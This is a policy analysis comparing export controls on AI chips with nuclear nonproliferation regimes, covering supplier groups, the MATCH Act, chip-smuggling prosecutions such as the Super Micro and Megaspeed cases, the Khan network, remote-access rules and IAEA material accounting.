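The United States and the Soviet Union sacrificed little by cooperating, because both already had nuclear weapons and the rules restricted other countries. Each also had influence over its own allies. The United States promised to defend allies that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Neither had to police the other's allies or give up the technology that the controls covered.

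American officials did put pressure on other members of the London group, though. In the 1970s they pressed France to cancel sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and France eventually did. They also pressed West Germany over a large nuclear deal with Brazil, but West Germany went ahead with it.

### What happens when a large member wants an exception

In 2008 the group made an exception for India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. India had never joined the NPT and had tested more weapons in 1998, so it could not meet the 1992 condition of safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The United States wanted to sell it civilian reactors and pressed the other members to agree. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and continue its pause in testing.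 In return, members may sell to its safeguarded civilian facilities.

India's exemption can be defended because it brought more of the country's facilities under inspection. But it also showed other governments that a powerful supplier could bend the group's main rule for a country it wanted as a partner. China joined the group in 2004 and later built more reactors for Pakistan, which also lacks full safeguards, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them. When India applied to join in 2016, China and other members objected, and the consensus rule has kept India out.

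Countries outside the group have complained that suppliers impose conditions on them without giving them a say. The group replies that confidential meetings allow frank discussion and that it publishes the results. China makes a similar complaint about chip controls, but it is now a member of the nuclear group.

### How the chip controls work

The American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when BIS started requiring licenses to send advanced processors, and the equipment to make them, to China. Since 2023 the controls have mainly classified chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The most restricted category starts at 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese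 market with a TPP of about 2,400.

A limit on American exports would achieve little if a factory in Taiwan could make the same chip for a Chinese customer. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending US export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of an early version of the rule, although both companies are foreign. In December 2024 BIS applied the rule to high-bandwidth memory, including stacks made in South Korea, with a threshold low enough to cover every type then in production.

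The United States needed other governments' cooperation to restrict chipmaking machines. The Netherlands had already kept ASML from sending EUV machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licenses for some of the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own controls that July. Neither country's rules named China, but China was widely understood to be the target. When BIS extended American export controls to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own.

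The United States has since loosened its policy on finished chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The sales were never a reliable business, and Nvidia has now stopped them. Still, the change makes it awkward to ask a Dutch company to give up Chinese customers to keep China from making its own chips.

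### No suppliers group for chips

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, already covers dual-use technology, including electronics. But its decisions require consensus, so Russia, a member, can block them. The United States has therefore worked mainly through its own law and talks with individual allies.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, does not fill the role of the missing group. Its members want secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips, and their founding declaration mentions protecting sensitive technology. But the declaration only states shared aims. It contains no control list or system of denial notices, and it does not oblige any member to refuse a sale.

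The Dutch government seems to think that joining a US chip pact does not oblige it to match American controls. The Netherlands joined one, presumably Pax Silica, in June 2026. That same month its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was in Washington lobbying against tighter limits on ASML (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

### Congress gives the allies a deadline

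Sjoerdsma went to Washington over the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026. The bill would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment. In effect, the bill would set an end date for the December 2024 exemption.

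McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the bill would go well beyond EUV lithography and ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most advanced kind China can still buy. These machines print through a thin layer of water, which sharpens the image. Servicing matters nearly as much as sales because the machines need regular repairs, parts and software updates. An earlier version of the bill would have barred companies from servicing restricted tools in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for American permission, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

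Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He thinks the bill goes too far, partly because it covers technology that cannot make AI chips, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026). He also said his government would try to keep the bill from taking effect if Congress passed it. Ten Dutch lawmakers want the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach beyond American borders, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026).

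IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is nearly all its business in China, which ASML expects to provide about 20 percent of its sales this year, or some €9 billion a year at the third-quarter rate of €11.7 billion. But China's share is down from almost a third in 2025, and ASML has more orders from elsewhere than it can fill, so the Dutch could probably absorb the loss. They object more strongly to another country's legislature deciding Dutch export policy.

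The AI Overwatch Act, which covers finished chips, would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and similarly powerful chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. This would take some of the decision away from the president, which is reasonable given how often the policy has changed.

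Neither bill was law as of December 5, 2026. House and Senate leaders had agreed to put both into the annual defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act on tracking exported chips. Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed on December 3. The combined text was due within days, and McGuire thought Congress would probably pass all three by the end of the year. Details such as the servicing rule could still change until Congress passes the text.

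The precedent for a late removal is the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones and was left out of the defense bill a year earlier. The White House had reportedly opposed it after protests from Nvidia, according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025). Nvidia is in a weaker position this time, with senators questioning its chief executive about smuggled chips. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that Beijing had also objected to the plan to add the three measures, calling it a threat to global supply chains.

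### Where chips meet the conditions and where they do not

The nuclear suppliers succeeded, to the extent they did, because there were few of them, they shared an interest in refusing sales, and they agreed on what to control and whom to refuse. The suppliers of AI hardware meet some of these conditions better than others.

| | Few suppliers | Shared interest | Agreed list | Agreed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
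| EUV machines | One company | Yes, so far | Yes | China, in practice |
| Older DUV machines | A few companies | Partial | Disputed | China, in practice |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three companies in two countries | Uncertain | American | China, under US law |
| Finished AI chips | Mostly US designers | Washington keeps changing its mind | American, often revised | China, with exceptions |

EUV lithography comes closest to the nuclear case. Because only ASML makes the machines, the Dutch government has been able to keep them out of China for years.

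Undercutting is again a problem with older DUV machines. Nikon makes immersion machines in Japan, so it could take sales lost to a Dutch-only ban. American toolmakers complain of the same problem with Tokyo Electron. A system of denial notices would help and would probably offend the Dutch less than a 150-day ultimatum, but it would be slower and would not settle how old a machine must be before selling it is harmless.

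For memory chips, the United States has relied more on its power over Korean companies than on agreement with the Korean government. Samsung and SK hynix both have large factories in China, which gives Beijing a way to retaliate. Because there are only three suppliers, a written agreement among Washington, Seoul and the companies looks feasible, but the Korean government would have to want one.

Finished chips should be easy to control, since American-designed chips provided about 97 percent of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in late 2025. TSMC makes most of those chips, and Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own restricted list in 2025. The main problem is that US policy is hard for partners to follow. The United States approved H200 sales in one year and may ban Blackwell sales in the next.

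Keeping a shared list up to date would also be difficult. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's last full review of its lists took from 2010 to 2013 and produced 54 amendments. Centrifuge technology changes slowly enough for that pace, but AI chips go through at least one new generation in three years. A chip list that needed the consent of 48 governments would be out of date before they finished it.

### When the target is also a supplier

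The comparison is weakest on the fourth condition, an agreed target. The nuclear rules are based on conduct, so a state that puts all its nuclear activities under safeguards can generally buy nuclear goods, regardless of its alliances. The chip rules single out China, and no change to its data centers would make it eligible. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would replace this with a standard that any state could meet, but no government has adopted it.

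During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods, including advanced computers, to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in 1949. Its members argued for decades over which goods to restrict. In the 1980s it emerged that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets equipment suited to making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom still lasted until 1994, partly because its other members relied on the United States to protect them from the Soviet Union.

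The chip controls have more in common with CoCom than with the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This changes what supporters can expect from the controls, but it is not a reason to drop them. CoCom slowed the Soviet Union without its cooperation, while the nuclear rules relied partly on Soviet help. China accounts for a fifth of ASML's sales, whereas the Soviet Union was a minor customer for Western technology.

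China can also sell AI chips. Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 were small compared with Nvidia's, but on paper their computing power would equal that of six clusters of 20,000 H100s, each able to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. Chinese companies want most of those chips themselves. If China had chips to spare, a government that Washington had refused could buy from Huawei, and notices shared among American allies would not stop the sale.

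A group that included China could close that gap and would suit the aim of keeping large clusters from rogue states. China would have reasons to join, as the Soviet Union did in 1975. But the United States would have to sell to China on the same terms as to everyone else, and Congress is moving toward stricter terms for China. Without China in the group, the other suppliers can still slow China down for as long as the Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese governments are willing to cooperate.

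## Whether end-use checks can stop smuggling networks

End-use checks are meant to catch approved buyers who pass goods on to anyone suppliers have agreed to refuse. They did little to stop the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, whose network traded in nuclear equipment from the 1980s to 2003 and was eventually exposed by intelligence agencies. Smugglers of AI chips move far more goods than Khan's network did, and their customers usually break no local law by using the chips.

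### How a check works

An end-use check starts with a signed declaration that the exporter collects from the buyer before a controlled sale. In it, the buyer names the final user, the place and the purpose, and promises not to pass the goods on without American permission.

If the sale needs a license, BIS can order a pre-license check before it decides. An official, often one of the bureau's export control officers at a US embassy, visits the buyer to check whether the company exists, does the business it claims to do, and has a use for the quantity it ordered.

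After delivery, BIS can order a post-shipment verification, in which an officer asks to see the goods, compares them with the export papers and asks how the buyer uses them. If the officer cannot confirm that the buyer is genuine, BIS may put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for American suppliers to sell to it.

American officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent to carry out end-use checks. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and sends an official along. Beijing used to delay many of them. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, BIS would put the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days BIS could move it to the Entity List, whose members can buy controlled American goods only under licenses that BIS usually refuses. China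 then let more visits go ahead, and in August 2023 BIS took 27 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. The threat of listing works on a company that wants to keep buying under its own name, but hardly at all on a shell company that its owners can abandon.

BIS also has to check every kind of dual-use good, from machine tools to chemicals. It carried out about 1,500 checks in fiscal 2023, while it receives close to 40,000 license applications a year. It had a little under 600 staff in 2024, and as late as 2025 one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress gave the bureau $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. Nvidia's data-center business takes in $235 million in about six hours, at the rate the company reported in 2026. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that members of both parties have objected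 to a proposal to cut the bureau's budget.

License rules, as well as money, limit end-use checks. A pre-license check can happen only when a sale needs a license, and until November 2026 exporters could send advanced AI chips to most buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand without one. BIS therefore had no routine chance to check those buyers before the chips left.

### What nuclear buyers agree to

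Countries that buy American reactors and fuel accept stricter terms. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act allows such sales only under a cooperation agreement between the two governments and lists the terms the agreement should contain. The buyer needs American consent to pass the goods to a third country or to enrich or reprocess the material, including plutonium that forms in an American-supplied reactor. If a state without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device, or ends or breaks its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States may demand its exports back.

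A reactor that has run for twenty years is hard to ship back to its supplier, so the right of return is mostly a threat. The consent right is more useful day to day because the IAEA already counts the material and has a good chance of noticing if some of it leaves.

The US claims a similar consent right over chips. A company in Singapore that resells an Nvidia H100 to a Chinese buyer without a license breaks American law, even if no American takes part. But Singapore has not signed an agreement to enforce that law, and Washington has no right to demand the chip back. The terms for licensed sales to China are a little closer to the nuclear model. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the Chinese recipient of licensed chips must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Sales of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what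 the seller ships to customers in the United States. These conditions apply to companies, though, and the Chinese government has made no commitments of its own.

### The Khan network

In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. The job gave him access to secret centrifuge documents, some of which he translated. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of which companies made the parts. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

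Khan's laboratory in Pakistan bought much of what it needed from European companies, and many of the sales were legal because no control list yet covered the parts. By the late 1980s Khan and his associates were selling too. Three states are known to have bought from them:

- **Iran** received centrifuge designs and some parts after a meeting in Dubai in 1987. It bought more in the mid-1990s, when it paid about $3 million for two containers of equipment, according to a Malaysian police inquiry.
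- **North Korea** got nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president. In 2010 it showed American visitors a plant that appeared to hold about 2,000.
- **Libya** was the largest customer. From 1997 it tried to buy a complete enrichment plant, eventually with 10,000 centrifuges, and it also received a bomb design. Estimates of the price start at about $100 million.

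The business was spread across several countries. Khan's Sri Lankan associate B. S. A. Tahir ran much of the trade from Dubai, which had weak export controls at the time. Businessmen from Switzerland, Germany, Britain, Turkey and South Africa made or arranged different parts. A workshop in Malaysia, Scomi Precision Engineering, made thousands of components for Libya's centrifuges. The company said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted that it had not known their purpose.

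An officer who visited that workshop would have found a real engineering company with a real contract from a trading company in Dubai. The deception happened further along the supply chain, so checking one buyer at a time was a poor way to find it.

American and British intelligence agencies did better because they had sources inside the network. In October 2003 they tracked the BBC China, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. The ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. Libya was already in secret talks with London and Washington, and that December it announced it would give up its weapons programs. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, saying he had acted without his government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest for five years. Khan later retracted the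 confession.

The seizure came about 16 years after the first offer to Iran. Western agencies had known of Khan since the 1970s, and part of the delay was deliberate, because they wanted to learn how far the network reached before breaking it up.

### What governments changed afterward

The network had used countries where selling centrifuge parts was no crime. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. States must pass laws against such trade, guard the materials and run export controls. The resolution binds all UN members, including those that never signed the NPT. Enforcement is weak because the UN committee that collects reports and offers help cannot punish a state that does little.

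President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, a few months before the BBC China seizure, and more than 100 states have since endorsed it. They promise to stop and search suspicious cargo where their laws allow, and they hold practice exercises. The initiative creates no new legal powers, and China has not joined. Some American officials cited the seizure as an early success for the initiative, while others said the operation had begun separately.

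Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, after criticism over the centrifuge workshop and other smuggling cases. In July 2025 the government used the act to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips.

### The Super Micro case

The largest American prosecution over AI chips concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Taiwan manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert servers to China. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United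 States to Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to China, including at least $510 million worth in about three weeks of April and May 2025.

Prosecutors in the case say the defendants prepared for end-use checks. The group allegedly filled the buyer's warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. It then allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection, which NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the inspectors were deceived. Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations.

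Super Micro's own compliance staff were suspicious of the buyer and, as its purchases grew, held up shipments and ordered audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted and the audits weakened. If that is true, the staff flagged the right customer, but the controls failed because senior people at the company were helping that customer.

AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme, and its chief executive says the three men deceived the company.

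The buyer was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok company that prosecutors did not name or charge in the March indictment. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that $2.5 billion of servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. If a server with eight H100s costs roughly $300,000, the money buys about 8,300 of them, which draw 85 megawatts before cooling. An official could have asked where the electricity would come from without visiting the site.

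### How Megaspeed became a trusted customer

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, raises a harder problem because much of what it did was probably legal. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned unlicensed sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. About three weeks later, a newly created Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. McGuire takes these dates from the *New York Times*.

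At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. But the Chinese technology company Alibaba signed up as its main customer, and billions of dollars in financing followed. Alibaba also reportedly lent it money, secured against Megaspeed's Malaysian business. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Sellers needed no license because the buyer was, on paper, Singaporean.

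Megaspeed's partner status presumably reassured lenders and sellers, though it did not prove that anyone had vetted the company closely. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers. One source may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres could buy AI chips freely because US export controls do not stop sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States.

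US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips ended up in China. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, and Nvidia says it has now found substantially all the chips, after an audit that initially failed to account for all of them. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without the expected processors. Those processors could have gone to China, or the company could have kept them somewhere else.

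### The Senate hearing

After years of assurances to the contrary, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on December 3 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought he probably became aware of the possibility around 2025. He did not tell the senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

In his written statement, Huang said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. He has admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. He told the committee that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on export controls.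 It has also told partners, including Dell and Super Micro, to suspend deliveries of its AI servers to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries, according to Thailand Business News' *Nvidia Freezes AI Server Deliveries to Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries* (2026).

McGuire sees the affair as at least a massive compliance failure and thinks it shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. This seems right but incomplete. A seller earns money on each chip and loses some by asking questions. Nuclear suppliers face the same temptation, which is why governments license their sales one by one. But BIS, with 600 people, could not know Nvidia's customers as well as Nvidia does. It would do better to make the company report what it knows and to punish it for ignoring warnings.

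The committee also wants to hear from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and has authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### How much gets through

Prosecutors have brought many smaller cases. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. Its *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes charges in Florida against two Americans and two Chinese nationals over exports of Nvidia chips. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. Defendants are presumed innocent unless they plead guilty or a court convicts them.

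According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. The company disputes the filings.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. This is one analyst's estimate, and because the rentals were mostly legal, it does not measure how often enforcement failed. Still, the figure is plausible. Two people who know the former Megaspeed executive told *The Information* that she helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, in deals worth at least $7.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If each of the 240,000 chips matched an H100, those deals would equal about a quarter of that total. Nobody has proved the 240,000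 figure in court, and some of those chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.

Even if the estimate is right, the controls have had some effect. Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more chips if they could have ordered them openly from Nvidia, and they now pay middlemen and risk losing a supplier overnight. But controls that leak on this scale cannot work the way the rules for fissile material do, although supporters compare the two. Nuclear safeguards must guard against losses of a few kilograms because terrorists need only a small amount of plutonium for a bomb. Chip controls meant only to keep China behind can tolerate more leakage.

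### Renting instead of buying

A company that cannot import a chip can rent one in another country. This is called remote access: the customer sends its data and programs to a data center over the internet and gets the results back. Until November 2026, it was generally legal for a Chinese company to train a model this way on chips it could not buy, as long as neither the owner of the chips nor the owner's parent company was headquartered in China.

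Renting a data center is roughly like paying a foreign plant to enrich uranium, which a state can do without owning a centrifuge. But enriched uranium is a physical shipment that the seller can count and the IAEA can safeguard when it arrives, while the renter of a data center takes away a file. An officer on an end-use visit would find every chip in the rack where the buyer had promised to keep it, but could not tell by looking who was using it.

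The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on November 19, 2026, and sets out two main requirements.

Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data center, anywhere in the world, needs a US license if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The law firm Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), or roughly 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data center or to several that are linked and operate as one. It also applies if plans change after the sale, so a data center that bought its chips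 for European customers would need a license before renting that much computing to a Chinese customer. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face export restrictions.

The second requirement is a license to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers unusually likely to be used for diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the government receives the required monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*). The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

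The rule also removes the unused control on model weights and limits how chip designers in the affected countries can have advanced chips made at foreign factories. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

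The license requirement for the five countries is the bigger change for end-use checks, because BIS can now examine a buyer like Megaspeed or OBON before the chips ship and refuse a license. Aivres would also need a license to sell to a Singaporean company, although it can still buy chips inside the United States. The requirement gives a small bureau many new applications to review, many of them from honest data centers.

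The remote-access requirement sets a strict limit on cluster size. At the rate used earlier for a 20,000-chip cluster, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so no leading model could be trained on a cluster under the limit. But the requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, even though they run on the same chips that train language models. BIS would have to rely on the data center to report whether a Chinese customer was running a recommender system or training a language model. The limit also applies to each data center or linked group, so it does not directly cap how much one customer can rent in total.

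Singapore responded that it does not condone companies that use their association with the country to get around other states' laws. A Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centers, and Malaysia is checking whether anyone has re-exported chips brought into the country.

### The two trades compared

| | Khan network | AI chip diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Parts for thousands of centrifuges, for three known states | Allegedly 240,000 chips through one group of companies |
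| Price | From about $100 million for Libya's whole program | About $2.5 billion of servers in one prosecution |
| Law at the destination | Iran and Libya hid the purchases in breach of their IAEA obligations | Using the chips is generally no crime in China |
| Discovery | Informers, a seized ship, uranium particles, Libya's disclosure | Audits, criminal investigators, journalists, business records |

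Khan's associates had few possible customers because centrifuge parts were valuable only to a government with a secret program, so losing one customer could ruin the business. Thousands of Chinese companies can make money with an Nvidia server, and the alleged chip deals work out to about $31,000 a chip. If American prosecutors shut down one middleman, the remaining buyers will pay another.

Laws in transit countries also help smugglers. Zafar (2026) notes in *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* that re-exporting chips to China is not itself a crime under Taiwanese law. Singapore has charged an executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, with fraud. Hess (2026) reports in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* that prosecutors accuse him and three others of misrepresenting themselves to obtain servers that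 they then sent to China. He has pleaded not guilty. Fraud law protects sellers from lying customers, so it might not apply if the seller knew where the goods were going. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 addressed such legal gaps for nuclear parts by requiring every state to pass its own laws. A similar resolution on chips bound for China cannot pass while China has a veto, although one limited to terrorist groups might.

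Timing may be the greatest difference between nuclear and chip smuggling. Libya had not enriched any significant amount of uranium when the BBC China's cargo was seized, and would have needed years to do it, so a discovery 16 years into the network's life still stopped its largest customer. Chips are useful as soon as they are plugged in. At $31,000 per chip, the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025 would hold about 16,000 chips. If those were H100s in a single cluster, they could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about six months. Commerce Department inspectors came to the warehouse in December, roughly seven months after the last of those shipments.

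Officials who enforce chip export controls have one advantage over those who pursued A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. Khan's network could order parts from any competent workshop, and nobody could watch them all. Only a few companies design the chips and make the servers, so a government can question them about an unknown customer with a billion-dollar order while the servers are still in the factory. That costs less than sending an officer to look for the servers in a warehouse in Bangkok.

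## Whether chips can be counted like nuclear material

An end-use check covers one buyer on one day. The IAEA depends more on material accounting, which runs all year and covers all the nuclear material a state has declared. AI chips look well suited to this kind of accounting because they come in whole units, each with its own serial number.

### The material balance

An operator draws a boundary, for example around one building in a factory, and takes stock inside it at regular intervals. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the sum for the period between one stocktaking and the next:

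Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts include any plutonium that forms inside the boundary, and shipments include waste and losses to radioactive decay. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 300 and ships 350. It should have 450 left. If the operator measures only 444, 6 kilograms are unaccounted for. A negative result means the operator measured more plutonium than the plant should have according to its records.

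Whether 6 kilograms is a worrying amount depends on how much material a bomb takes. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make one bomb. This includes material that would be lost in processing, so it is more than the minimum needed for an explosion. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts, and bases its deadlines for detecting a loss on those times. The deadlines below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary. The agency may relax them for a state if it is satisfied that the state is hiding nothing.

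| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as a pure compound | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

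### Why large plants are hard to check

Accounting is easy at most power reactors, where the uranium sits in numbered fuel assemblies that an inspector can count. According to the glossary, the balance for separate items like these should be exactly zero, and any other result is a problem to investigate. Accounting is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where the plutonium flows through pipes and tanks as a liquid. Operators have to estimate the amount from samples, and some plutonium sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste, so nobody expects the balance to be zero.

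The IAEA has standard figures for the measurement error in a plant's material balance, including 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for a separate waste store. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error on that amount is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so an honest operator could easily come up that much short.

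Even a larger theft might not set off an alarm. Inspectors try to keep false alarms to 5 percent or less. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, they can't raise an alarm until about 130 kilograms appear to be missing. For a 90 percent chance of detection, which the IAEA counts as high, the loss would have to reach about 234 kilograms, enough for 29 bombs.

Taking stock every month helps, because 1 percent of a month's output is only 6.7 kilograms. Inspectors would then have a 90 percent chance of noticing a loss of about 20 kilograms. But someone who removed one kilogram a month would stay well within the margin of error and have enough for a bomb in eight months. The glossary lists this method as "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). It is a good reason for the agency to use cameras and seals as well as accounting.

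### Tokai and North Korea

Japan had already faced this problem at its older reprocessing plant in Tokai. In January 2003 an official said that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than the spent fuel was estimated to contain. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the shortfall was enough for 25 bombs.

By April the government had cut the shortfall to 59 kilograms. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), 106 kilograms had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, 29 had decayed, and another 12 had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. In UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA said that the plant had measured its waste incorrectly and that the agency remained confident nobody had diverted any material. The agency had inspected Tokai since 1977,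 but it and Japan did not agree on random sampling of the liquid waste in the storage tanks until 1996.

The remaining 59 kilograms are about 0.8 percent of the plutonium that should have been in the fuel. That is within the error the IAEA expects, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. Arithmetic alone could not have justified the IAEA's confidence, so the agency must also have relied on its other inspection work.

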